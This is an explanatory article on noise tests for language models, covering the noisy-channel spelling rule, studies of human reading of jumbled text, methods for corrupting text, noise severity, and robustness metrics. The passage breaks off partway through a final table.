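# Noise as a test of how language models read corrupted text

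## Two sources of information in reading damaged text

In a noise test, researchers damage a text on purpose, give it to a language model, and compare the result with what the model does on the clean text. The damage may be typing errors, letters in the wrong order, random strings inserted between words, or, for models that take images of text, blur. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives estimates of error rates in real text that range from 1 or 2 percent in carefully retyped print to 10 or 15 percent in web queries. Noise tests help predict how a product will handle such errors, and they also help show how a model reads, in particular how much it guesses from the surrounding text.

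*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The model generates text by choosing a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. During training, it makes such predictions over an enormous body of text, much as a player does in a game that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon around 1950, guessing a hidden passage word by word and learning the right answer after each guess.

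Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. Common English words mostly get one token each, while a 12-word German title in the same textbook becomes 27 tokens. A misspelled word tends to split into different tokens from the correct one, so a one-letter error can change much more of the model's input than that letter.

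Training gives a model a strong language prior, a learned expectation of which text is likely regardless of the particular input. People have one too, which is why they can finish a friend's sentence and why they find it hard to proofread their own writing.

In communication theory, noise is anything that disturbs a message, such as a slip of the tongue, chatter in a café, or a lapse of attention. Researchers who test language models use the word more narrowly. A noise perturbation is a controlled, usually random change they make to an input text to see how the output changes.

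A reader can use two sources of information to identify a damaged word. One is the word form, meaning the letters and their order. In "the docter", the surviving letters are enough to identify the word. The other is the semantic context, the meaning of the surrounding text, which makes some words likelier than others. If a coffee stain covers the word after "she locked the door and put the key in her", most people will read "pocket" or "bag" without seeing any of its letters. Ordinary reading combines the two sources, but an observer can't easily tell how much each contributes, because on ordinary text both usually lead to the same word.

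### The noisy-channel rule

There is a standard way to combine the two sources. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and at IBM applied it to spelling correction around 1990. They treated a misspelling as a correct word that had passed through a noisy channel, which sometimes swaps, drops or adds letters. The task is then to work back from the word on the page to the word the writer had in mind:

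$$P(\text{intended} \mid \text{seen}, \text{context}) \;\propto\; P(\text{intended} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{seen} \mid \text{intended})$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the intended word given the text around it, which a language model supplies. The other factor, the channel model, is the probability that a writer who meant that word would have produced the letters on the page. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, assuming that slips depend on the intended word and not on the rest of the sentence. The formula uses ∝ ("is proportional to") because it omits division by the overall probability of the seen word, which is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their order.

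Suppose a page shows "a letter form my mother", and the context gives "from" a probability of 0.98 and "form" a probability of 0.0001. Suppose also that a writer who means "from" types "form" once in a thousand times, and a writer who means "form" types it correctly 99 times in a hundred.

| Intended word | Probability from context | Probability of seeing "form" | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
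| from | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 91% |
| form | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 9% |

"From" is the more probable reading, even though the letters on the page spell "form". The context makes "from" 9,800 times as probable as "form", while the letters make "form" 990 times as probable as "from", so the combined odds are about ten to one in favor of "from". Other candidates, such as "for" with a stray "m", would add too little to matter.

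The answer depends on both factors. If the writer is ten times as careful, and types "form" for "from" only once in ten thousand times, the two products are almost equal and neither word is clearly more likely. If instead someone shuffles the surrounding words until the context favors neither word, the odds are 990 to 1 in favor of "form". Many noise tests make roughly this second change to a model's input.

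The two sources can be almost evenly balanced, as in Jurafsky and Martin's example of the real misspelling "acress". The two best corrections are "actress" and "across". "Across" is about thirteen times as common in English, but the error that turns "actress" into "acress" is about thirteen times as likely as the one that turns "across" into "acress". With word frequency alone as the prior, "across" scores slightly higher, but the correct word is "actress", since the text read "a stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". When the prior also includes the neighbouring words "versatile" and "whose", "actress" becomes more than a hundred times as probable as "across" in that position, which is enough to select the right word.

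A dictionary will flag "acress" because it is not an English word, but it will not flag "form" typed in place of "from". Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that 25 to 40 percent of spelling errors are valid words, and these errors cannot be detected from the letters alone.

### Understanding and copying

The right reading of "a letter form my mother" depends on the task. Comprehension means working out what the writer meant, so someone who wants to know what the letter is about should read "from". Transcription means reproducing exactly what the writer wrote, so someone copying the page for a court, an archive or a study of children's spelling should write "form". A transcriber who writes "from" has replaced the damaged word with its likely original instead of copying it.

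The noisy-channel rule applies to both comprehension and transcription, but the hidden word is the one the writer intended in comprehension and the one on the paper in transcription. The writer's slips are therefore part of the channel only in comprehension. When a transcriber reads sharp print, there is almost no noise between the paper and the eye, so context should count for almost nothing. If the print is blurred, context is legitimate evidence, but it should be evidence about what people actually write, including typos. A transcriber with a prior learned from clean, edited prose will err toward text that is more correct than the original.

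This problem arose early in spelling correction. The basic method, applied to every word of a text, replaces correct but rare words, especially names, with more common ones. The usual remedy, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, is to change a word only if the correction scores higher than the typed word by a set margin. A margin of a hundred to one would leave "form" unchanged, but it would also leave many real errors, and no margin prevents both wrong corrections and missed errors.

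A wrong guess can change the meaning of a text. In *FiRo*, Nguyen and Chen (2023) give an example in which a preprocessing method built to resist typos changed Alex Trebek from the "host" of Jeopardy! to its "heart". A reader can also mistake a real difference for a typo. In their other example, Tom testifies against John in one sentence and refuses to turn on his friend in the other. The sentences contradict each other, but changing the second "Tom" to "Tim" removes the contradiction, and a reader in a hurry might well take that one-letter difference for a slip. Nguyen and Chen treat this as a trade-off between fidelity (keeping the content of the input) and robustness (giving the same output despite noise), and they point out that a system that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust but useless.

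### What people do

Human readers and listeners are a natural comparison because they face the same problem and psychologists have studied them for much longer. The best-known claim about them is that the order of the letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in place. It comes from an internet hoax, a paragraph that circulated in 2003 and was credited to "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy". No such research had taken place at Cambridge.

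Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eyes of thirty students as they read 80 sentences. In some versions, about 40 percent of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Swaps inside the word slowed them to 227, swaps at the end to 189, and swaps at the beginning to 163, more than a third below their normal speed. They still answered questions about the sentences accurately, though half of them reported a few words they had not understood.

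Readers can understand text with jumbled letters, but they read it more slowly. Replacing letters slows them much more. In a 1975 experiment that Rayner and colleagues cite, reading time tripled when letters inside a word were replaced with dissimilar ones ("prkylem" for "problem") and quadrupled when the replacement came at the start ("fyoblem"). If readers identified damaged words mainly from context, it should matter little whether letters were moved or replaced. Rayner and colleagues conclude that readers "cannot rely exclusively on context".

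Readers still rely partly on context. Matt Davis, of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, found that the hoax paragraph was easy to read for reasons its author had not mentioned. Short words hardly change under the scrambling, small grammatical words stay intact, most of the swaps involve neighbouring letters, and the text is predictable. When he scrambled news sentences by the same rule, some were nearly unreadable, such as one about a doctor who had admitted "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet". A correspondent sent him the sentence "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which can be unscrambled as sherpas with pitons and plates or as shapers with points and pleats. Without wider context, a reader cannot tell which is right.

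The contribution of context is easier to measure for speech, because an experimenter can turn the noise up and down. Miller, Heise and Lichten did so in 1951, and *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition* (Boothroyd and Nittrouer, 1988) reports that at certain noise levels listeners recognised up to 30 percentage points more words when the words came in sentences. Kalikow and colleagues turned the effect into a clinical test in 1977. The listener hears sentences against a babble of voices and repeats the last word, which is predictable from the sentence in some items but not in others. The difference in scores between the two kinds of item indicates how well the person uses context. Boothroyd and Nittrouer devised a formula that expresses the benefit of context as one number. They also found that even knowing that a sound is a word helps. With speech and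 noise equally loud, their listeners got 58 percent of short real words right and 31 percent of nonsense syllables.

None of this shows whether people weigh the two sources as the noisy-channel rule prescribes. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested this with whole sentences whose literal meaning is absurd. For example, people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and were asked whether the daughter received something. A literal reader answers no, while one who suspects a missing "to" answers yes. According to the summary by Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, people chose the sensible reading 30 to 50 percent of the time when one missing or extra small word would explain the oddity. They did so under 10 percent of the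 time for "The ball kicked the girl", which takes two changes to repair. Readers were also more likely to assume that a word had been left out than that one had been added.

People also chose the sensible reading more often when the materials seemed more error-prone, which changes the channel model. They chose it less often when absurd sentences were frequent enough to look deliberate, which changes the prior. Both shifts are in the direction the rule predicts.

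Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mandarin, with more of these repairs in reading than in listening. The theory had to be revised after later experiments showed that people also allow for swapped phrases, as in "The package fell from the floor to the table", a kind of error that the original account of the noise left out. Researchers still disagree about where the non-literal answers come from. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025), some hold that people misread the sentence, and others that they read it correctly but make a mistake when answering the question.

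One study seems to contradict this account. In *Do we rely on good-enough processing in reading*, Zdorova, Malyutina and colleagues (2023) expected noise to push Russian readers toward plausible meanings. They used sentences such as "Dima worked with the doctor of the president, who treated small children", with a case ending that made it clear that the president treated the children. Even without noise, readers often chose the plausible meaning. They answered only 52 percent of questions about these sentences correctly in one experiment and 43 percent in the other, against about 74 percent for sensible sentences. Noise did not reliably lower accuracy further on the implausible sentences. In the first experiment, a babble of podcasts through headphones lowered it from 52 to 46 percent, a drop that did not differ significantly from the one on sensible sentences. In the second, idioms flashing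 up around the text lowered it from 43 to 42 percent.

The kind of noise probably explains much of this. Zdorova and colleagues acknowledge that the babble and the idioms distracted the readers but never covered a letter of the sentence, and they add that stronger noise might have had an effect. Because the letters were intact, the channel factor in the rule should have changed little. The expected shift does appear when noise degrades the signal. In *Rational speech comprehension* (2022), listeners had to tell apart words that differed in one sound, and they relied more on the sentence when the noise masked that sound more. Almost all the tests on language models use noise that damages the signal rather than noise that only distracts.

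### What a noise test asks of a model

A model, like a person, can read damaged text correctly by recovering the words from the remaining letters or by filling the gaps with whatever its language prior makes likely. A correct answer does not show which source it used. The same is true of a good score on a test like the early one by Belinkov and Bisk (2018), which fed misspelled text to neural translation systems and measured how much the output suffered.

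To separate the two sources, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed, either by damaging the letters in a meaningful sentence or by using intact words that make no sense together. An input like "a letter form my mother" is even better, because the letters spell "form" but the context suggests "from". The experimenter can then check which word the model's output follows, and whether that changes when the instruction changes from "explain this" to "copy this exactly".

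## How noise is added to text and what each kind destroys

To add noise, a small program takes a text and returns a damaged copy. An experimenter has to know whether the program damages the letters or the context, and how it changes the tokens, since most models receive only tokens.

A toy tokenizer can illustrate how noise affects tokens. Its vocabulary holds the words "the", "doctor", "signed", "form" and "from", the fragments "doc", "sign", "for", "ed", "or" and "ro", and every single character. It reads each word from the left and always takes the longest piece that matches, so "the doctor signed the form" becomes five tokens, one for each word.

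### The operations

The simplest programs imitate typing errors. They choose a word and a position in it, then delete the letter there, substitute another, swap it with its neighbour or insert an extra one. From "doctor" this might give "docor", "doctpr" (p is next to o on the keyboard), "doctro" or "doctkor". The toy tokenizer no longer finds the whole word and splits it into fragments, giving "doc" and "or" after the deletion and "doc", "t" and "ro" after the swap. Real tokenizers do much the same. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) show in *TokSuite* that GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while the one for Meta's Llama 3.2 cuts it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model ByT5 reads text one byte at a time, so the same swap only reverses the last two of the word's six tokens.

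Scrambling programs rearrange the letters of a word. The milder version keeps the first and last letters in place, as in the Cambridge hoax. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines a scramble ratio for this version as the share of a word's inner letters that are shuffled. At a ratio of 0.5, "relationship" became "relatinioshp", with a run of five of its ten inner letters out of order. The harsher version shuffles every letter, and *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) scrambled up to every word in a text this way.

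Look-alike substitution replaces a character with one of nearly the same shape. Programs that imitate the mistakes of scanning software write 0 for O and 1 for I. Others replace a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic "о". The two look identical but have different codes, so the tokenizer no longer recognises the word, although a model reading an image of the page could not detect the change. A cruder method substitutes random characters. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), every character is equally likely to be replaced by a random letter, digit or punctuation mark.

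Adding invisible characters usually leaves the visible text unchanged. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes 256 "variation selectors", which modify the look of the character before them and normally display nothing themselves. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) insert one, two or three of them after every visible character, including spaces. A person still reads "the", but the tokenizer splits it into t, h and e with a meaningless mark after each. Some scripts need certain invisible characters. Farsi uses zero-width characters to control how letters join, and Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this is why misplaced ones did more harm in Farsi than in Chinese.

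The remaining programs act on whole words instead of letters. Wei and colleagues mask words with an underscore rather than delete them, because deletion would shorten the sentence and upset its grammar. Other programs shuffle word order. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) shuffle a short run of words, which turns "the most common eye color" into "the common most color eye".

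| Operation | Result | Tokens (toy tokenizer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | the doctor signed the form | 5 |
| Delete one letter | the docor signed the form | 6 |
| Substitute one letter | the doctpr signed the form | 8 |
| Swap two letters | the doctro signed the form | 7 |
| Insert one letter | the doctkor signed the form | 8 |
| Scramble inner letters | the dtocor sngied the from | 13 |
| Scramble all letters | eht rotcdo gdnsei hte mrfo | 21 |
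| Look-alikes (0 for o) | the d0ct0r signed the f0rm | 13 |
| Random letters (5 of 22) | tve dxctoq signeb the forw | 15 |
| One invisible character after each letter | the doctor signed the form | 44 |
| Mask two words | the _ signed the _ | 5 |
| Shuffle the words | form the signed doctor the | 5 |

The inner scramble turned "form" into "from", a common word with its own token, so nothing in the input marks it as damaged.

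Zhuo and colleagues also found that the harm depends on whether the tokenizer keeps the inserted characters separate. When they inserted a visible letter A instead of the invisible marks, one A per character did more harm than two. The tokenizer had been merging the single A with its neighbours into new tokens. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, one A no longer did more harm than two.

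Token counts leave out the other things that noise can damage. Zhuo and colleagues rate three kinds of noise for their effect on tokens and on human readability. With the other operations included, and with word form and context added, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Operation | Word form | Token boundaries | Context | Human readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few typos | Mostly kept | Broken in the affected words | Kept | Slightly lower |
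| Inner letters scrambled | Letters kept, order lost | Broken in most longer words | Weaker as more words change | Lower, and poor for long words |
| All letters scrambled | Letters kept, order lost | Close to one token per letter | Very weak if every word changes | Very low |
| Look-alikes | Shape kept, codes changed | Broken | Kept for a person | Almost unchanged |
| Random letters | Letters lost | Broken | Weaker as more words change | Falls fast with severity |
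| Invisible characters | Kept | Every letter separate | Kept | Unchanged |
| Words masked | Kept in the remaining words | Kept | Reduced | Words clear, sense patchy |
| Words shuffled | Kept | Kept | Vocabulary kept, order lost | Words clear, sense mostly gone |

The rows for letter noise include context because context is made of words, which can be scrambled too. If a program scrambles one word in a sentence, its neighbours can still help to identify it. If the program scrambles every word, the letters and the context get worse together, and the test can't separate their effects. Wei and colleagues avoid this by scrambling only a target word and masking the words around it separately. They use five levels of scrambling and five of masking, which gives 25 combinations.

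### How much noise

Researchers usually state severity as a percentage, but 5 percent of the words and 5 percent of the characters are very different amounts. Take a text of 100 words with five letters each. One typo in 5 percent of the words changes five letters and leaves 95 words untouched. Changing 5 percent of the characters changes about 25 letters, and they fall all over the text. If each character changes with probability $p$, a word of $L$ letters is damaged with probability

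$$1-(1-p)^L$$

For $p = 0.05$ and five letters this comes to about 23 percent, so 23 of the 100 words are damaged instead of five. The figure is 14 percent for three-letter words and 40 percent for ten-letter words, so character noise mainly damages the long words that tend to carry the subject matter. To damage only 5 percent of the five-letter words, the rate per character must be about 1 percent.

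Studies that corrupt the same share of words may still do very different amounts of damage. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, test at 10, 40 and 70 percent, and each selected word normally gets one typo. Zhuo and colleagues start at 30 percent, but each selected word gets a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion in turn, so "world" can become "wold", "w0ld", "w0dl" and finally "w0adl". Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, give their operations a 30 percent probability but cap them at ten words, which would limit the damage in a 300-word film review to about 3 percent of words. Moradi and Samwald instead make one to four changes per text, and a single change in a seven-word question already affects 14 percent of its words.

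The amount of noise also depends on which words are eligible. Zhuo and colleagues alter only words made of English letters and longer than two letters. Wei and colleagues choose target words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps whole, so their results apply to long, common words. When the first and last letters stay fixed, words of up to three letters can't change. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, report that such words make up about 44 percent of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. A text with "100 percent" inner scrambling therefore still has nearly half its words intact.

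The program makes the same random choices each time it is given the same starting number, called a seed. One seed may damage the word "not" while another leaves it intact, so if each model gets its own noise, a small difference between models may be luck. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) generates the damaged files once and gives every model the same ones. Wei and colleagues drew several sets with different seeds, and the results hardly changed across their 7,556 samples.

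The experimenter must also decide whether to damage the instruction. Zhao et al. and Zhuo et al. both leave it clean, since a model that misreads the task may fail even if it could read the problem. For programming problems, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) puts typos only in the plain-language description inside the code, because a typo in the code itself could break the program. These choices make the results easier to interpret, but such tests do not cover the misspelled instructions that chatbot users also write.

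### When noise can't be undone

Noise destroys information permanently when two different originals can produce the same damaged text. Invisible characters don't do this, because deleting them restores the original exactly. Scrambling keeps all the letters of a word, so usually only one dictionary word fits. Deleting letters is worse, because "cat" may be what is left of "cart", "cast", "coat" or "chat", and only the context can show which. A dictionary gives almost no help with numbers, since any string of digits is a valid number and nothing about "18 apples" shows that it used to be "13 apples". Zhao and colleagues therefore add no typos to numbers, whether written in digits or in words, and accept that this makes the noise a little less realistic.

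Zhuo and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why models performed better on shuffled letters than on heavy typos, even though people find the shuffled text harder to read. Shuffling keeps the same set of letters, while deletions and substitutions change it.

Sperduti and Moreo studied a case where the loss is easy to count. Their program puts the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order instead of shuffling them. "Form" stays the same because o comes before r, and "from" also becomes "form". A reader can then tell the two words apart only by context, which is easy in "a letter form my mother".

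Such collisions are rare in the vocabulary. The British National Corpus, split at spaces, has 1,094,782 distinct words. Sorting the inner letters makes 1,372 of them (0.12 percent) collide with another word. Sorting all the letters, so that "listen" and "silent" also collide, raises this to 13,904 (1.27 percent). Sperduti and Moreo see the rarity of collisions as one reason scrambling does so little harm.

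The share of the vocabulary that collides understates the problem, though, because the colliding words include common ones such as "from", "there", "could" and "with". Multiplying the number of colliding words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences for inner sorting and nearly 36 million for full sorting, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. Under full sorting, about one word in three could therefore be read as a different word.

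Context resolves most of these cases. Sperduti and Moreo hid the colliding word in each sentence and asked BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, which candidate was likelier. BERT chose the right one 96.58 percent of the time for inner sorting and 97.01 percent for full sorting. Some of that accuracy needs no context, since always choosing "with" over "whit" would almost never be wrong. BERT did much worse on rarer pairs that fit the same sentences, such as "spectre" and "sceptre", where it scored 39 percent. The test also shows only how well context works when every other word in the sentence is clean. Even then, a 3 percent error rate on 36 million sentences leaves about a million wrong words.

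The second half of the study trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia, one on normal text, one with inner letters sorted and one with all letters sorted. Sperduti and Moreo scored them on GLUE, a standard set of English-understanding tasks:

| Training text | 500,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.712 | – |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

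With four times the training, the inner-sorted model nearly caught up with the normal one, while the fully sorted one did not improve. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that inner sorting mostly hides information that more training can recover, and that full sorting destroys some of it. That fits the collision counts, but the comparison favors the inner-sorted model because it had more training than the normal one. Sorting hurt much more on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the normal model scored 0.195 and the sorted ones 0.106 and 0.072 after the same amount of training.

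Sorting always turns "little" into "liltte", and each model had a tokenizer built from its own kind of text, so "liltte" got a single token and was the only spelling of the word the model saw. These models therefore never had to unscramble anything, as Sperduti and Moreo acknowledge. The experiment measures how much information survives the sorting, not whether a model trained on normal text can read a scramble it has never seen.

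### Artificial errors and real ones

Random edits are easy to control but don't look much like the errors people make. Zhao and colleagues based their generator, MulTypo, on what is known about typing. It replaces a letter only with one on a neighbouring key, and it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. A word's chance of getting a typo is proportional to the square root of its length, and later letters in a word are more likely to be affected. The researchers asked at least 15 people per language whether the errors in a set of sentences looked natural. In English, people accepted on average 10 of 15 sentences from MulTypo and about 5 of 15 from a program that made the same four kinds of edit but ignored the keyboard layout. Arabic was the exception, with 6.0 accepted from MulTypo and 6.6 from the other program. Some of the rejections must be due to the number of typos, since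 a third of the sentences had a typo rate of 70 percent, which hardly anyone reaches when typing.

Scores depend on whether the typos are random or realistic. In an arithmetic test with a 40 percent typo rate, one of Google's Gemma 3 models scored 26.0 with plain random edits, 36.2 with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history and 42.7 with MulTypo. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because they met similar ones in training. But in Moradi and Samwald's older results, real misspellings did more damage than random edits. BERT scored 90.4 on a question-sorting task with clean text, 76 to 79 after various random changes to single letters, and 58.4 with common misspellings from a Wikipedia list. So it isn't safe to assume that real errors are easier. Collections of real edits can also contain changes that aren't typos. The set from Wikipedia's edit history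 includes cases where an editor replaced a word with one of a different meaning.

Edits designed for English may miss the errors people make in other languages. Korean groups the letters of each syllable into a block, and people type the letters one by one. One wrong key can turn 한 into 항, which changes only the last letter in the block. A program that treats the block as one character would replace the whole syllable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes existing tests for this and introduces one that edits the letters inside the block. MulTypo leaves out Chinese for a similar reason, because most people type it by spelling out the sound and then choosing a character. Altıntaş and colleagues avoid the problem by having native speakers write the variants themselves, such as Turkish typed on an English keyboard,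 where "ş" becomes "s". This limits the size of the test, and their general knowledge set starts from only 40 questions.

### Checking that the right answer survives

A noise test assumes that damaging a question doesn't change its correct answer. The "Tom" and "Tim" example showed that one letter can break this assumption, and the risk grows with severity. Nguyen and Chen warn that at high noise levels the correct answer may change without anyone noticing. They add that psychologists disagree about how much letter noise a reader can take without misunderstanding, so they test at several levels, from zero to seven changed words.

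In a 2021 study by Moradi and Samwald, 20 participants compared damaged texts with the originals. Each judged 30 samples with mild changes, such as letter edits, repeated words or a wrong verb tense, and on average 94 percent of these were understandable and kept their meaning. Each also judged 20 samples with riskier changes: deleted words, synonyms, added or removed negation, and changed word order. Of these, 39 percent made sense and kept the original answer, 12 percent made sense but needed a different answer, and 49 percent were meaningless.

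The researchers therefore checked the deletion, synonym and negation samples by hand, spending about a minute on each, correcting answers and discarding nonsense until they had 200 for each dataset. They did not do this for word order, although the participants had put it in the riskier group, so some of the drop in scores on reordered text may come from questions that no longer had a right answer.

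Checking by hand is slow, and later studies mostly use automatic rules. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) mainly deletes words that appear on a list of 508 filler words, such as "also" and "actually". For synonyms, *Prototype Transformer* (2026) keeps only sentence pairs that a separate language model rates above 0.75 for similarity, so the check depends on that model's accuracy.

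Singh and colleagues discard any sample whose word overlap with the original is below 0.7, where overlap is the number of words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. If a program changes two words in a sentence of ten different words, the texts share eight out of twelve, or 0.67, so they discard the sample. The rule therefore mainly limits changes to roughly 18 percent of the words. It does little to protect the meaning, because a sentence of ten different words that loses its "not" still scores 0.9.

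## Measuring how much a model relies on context

A drop in accuracy under noise doesn't show how much a model relies on context, because heavy reliance can produce a small drop or a large one, depending on which words the noise reaches. Suppose a model ignores letters and predicts every word from its neighbours. If a program scrambles only the last word of "she locked the door and put the key in her pocket", this model's score doesn't change, while a model that reads letters may get the word wrong. If the program scrambles every word, the first model has almost nothing left to predict from and may well do worse than the second.

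### Crossing word form with context

The remedy is to test all four combinations of the two sources, with the word form intact or damaged and the context present or removed. The table shows invented scores for two models naming one target word in a sentence.

| Target word | Context | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Present | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Damaged | Present | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Intact | Removed | 0.95 | 0.94 |
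| Damaged | Removed | 0.35 | 0.77 |

An ordinary noise test covers only the top two rows, where X and Y look identical, each dropping 15 points. The bottom row shows that on damaged words, context adds 46 points to X's score but only 4 to Y's, so X was mostly guessing from context and Y was mostly reading the letters.

The third row is a check. Clear letters should be enough to identify a word, so removing the context from an intact word should reduce performance only slightly. If performance drops a lot, either the model relies on context even when it doesn't need to, or the method of removing context disrupts the model in some other way.

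Studies of human hearing use the same design. In *The Korean Speech Recognition Sentences*, listeners heard sentences whose last word was either predictable or not, at two levels of noise. They recognised more words when the sentences were predictable and when the noise was weaker. For written text, Wei and colleagues' grid of scrambled targets and masked neighbours is a finer version of the four conditions.

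The task has to stay the same in all four, which is easy for naming or copying a word. It is harder for answering questions about a passage, because shuffling the passage to remove its meaning may also remove the answer.

### The common scores

Most studies don't cross the two factors. They compare accuracy on clean text with accuracy on noisy text, and report either the drop or the share of clean accuracy that the model kept:

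$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}} \qquad\qquad \text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{noisy}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The number of points a model loses and the share of its clean accuracy it keeps can give different impressions of the same results. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos to six multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy fell from 73.97 to 64.65 percent for GPT-5 and from 43.48 to 34.16 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Both lost 9.32 points, but GPT-5 kept 87 percent of its clean accuracy and Llama kept 79 percent.

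Neither score allows for lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that can't read the text at all still gets about 25 percent right. The relative performance gain in *Unnatural Error Correction*, by Cao and colleagues, subtracts this floor:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{random}}$ is the model's accuracy when random letters replace the letters of every word that the program could have scrambled. A relative gain of 100 percent means that scrambling did no harm, and 0 means that the scrambled text helped the model no more than random letters did. If the floor for the typo test is 25 percent, which is only roughly true of those six tests, GPT-5's relative gain is 81 percent and Llama's is 50 percent, because the 9.32 points Llama lost were half of its margin over guessing.

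Cao and colleagues measure a model's accuracy without a readable passage instead of assuming it is 25 percent. The model may rule out silly options or already know the answer, so it can score well above that.

Tasks in which the model writes text, such as copying or unscrambling, need a score for partly correct output. The usual score is based on edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The character error rate (CER) is the edit distance between the output and the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is calculated the same way, but with words instead of characters.

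Cao and colleagues asked models to restore scrambled sentences, and they defined a recovery rate as the share of the damage that the model repaired:

$$\text{recovery rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance from the original to the model's output}}{\text{edit distance from the original to the scrambled text}}$$

The formula printed in the paper has its sign reversed, so every successful recovery would give a negative rate. If "the form" becomes "teh from", the edit distance is 4. A model that answers "the from" reduces the distance to 2, a recovery rate of 50 percent. Its CER is 2 out of 8 characters, or 25 percent, and its WER is one word out of two, or 50 percent.

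The recovery rate depends on how much damage there was to repair. With a fifth of the words scrambled, GPT-4 left 1.49 wrong characters per sentence and had a recovery rate of 94.5 percent. With all the words scrambled, it left 4.79 wrong characters per sentence, but its rate rose to 96.5 percent because the scrambling had done about five times as much damage. The rate falls below zero when a model's output is further from the original than the scrambled text was.

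The score that comes closest to measuring reliance on context is the coherent–scrambled gap:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{coherent}} - A_{\text{scrambled}}$$

*MonkeyOCRv2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much models that transcribe images of documents rely on context. The model is asked to copy pages of normal text and matching pages with the characters shuffled, both exactly. If "tax" is shuffled to "xat", for example, the right answer is "xat". The letters are equally sharp on both kinds of page, so higher accuracy on the normal pages suggests that the model is using the language to help it read.

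### When a smaller gap doesn't mean less use of context

The gap between accuracy with and without context can understate how much a reader relies on context when accuracy without it is already high, a problem speech researchers met long ago. Suppose reader A gets 50 percent of blurred words right without context and 80 percent with it, while reader B gets 90 percent right without context and 99 percent with it. Reader A's gap is 30 points and reader B's is only 9, but context gave reader B 9 of the 10 points left to gain and reader A 30 of 50.

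Boothroyd and Nittrouer pointed out this problem in 1988. A score near 100 percent has no room to rise when context is added, and a score near zero has no room to fall when it is taken away. Even in the middle of the scale, they saw no reason to treat a rise from 20 to 30 percent as equal to a rise from 70 to 80. Their formula works with errors instead:

$$A_{\text{context}} = 1 - (1 - A_{\text{alone}})^k$$

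The argument for it is short. Treat the word's own signal and its context as two independent sources. A listener then misses the word only if both fail, so the error rate with context is the error rate for the word alone multiplied by the error rate for context alone. The neighbouring words reach the listener through the same noise as the target, so context fails more often whenever the target does. Boothroyd and Nittrouer assume that the logarithms of the two error rates stay in proportion. This makes the error rate in context equal to the error rate without it, raised to a constant power $k$:

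$$k = \frac{\log(1 - A_{\text{context}})}{\log(1 - A_{\text{alone}})}$$

If $k$ is 1, context does nothing. If $k$ is 2, context helps as much as a second, independent look at the word would.

For reader A, $k$ is log 0.2 divided by log 0.5, or about 2.3. For reader B, it is log 0.01 divided by log 0.1, or exactly 2. Their gaps differ by a factor of three, but the two readers benefit nearly equally from context. Reader B's gap is smaller mostly because it reads better without context.

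Boothroyd and Nittrouer checked the formula on forty students who listened to four-word sentences in noise. Some sentences made sense ("most birds can fly"), some were grammatical but odd ("ducks eat old tape"), and some were random words ("girls white car blink"). The table gives the average share of words each group recognised and the $k$ calculated from those averages. The noise level is the loudness of the speech relative to the noise, so −9 decibels is the hardest condition.

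| Noise level | Random words | Sensible sentences | Gap (points) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 dB | 16.9% | 37.1% | 20.2 | 2.5 |
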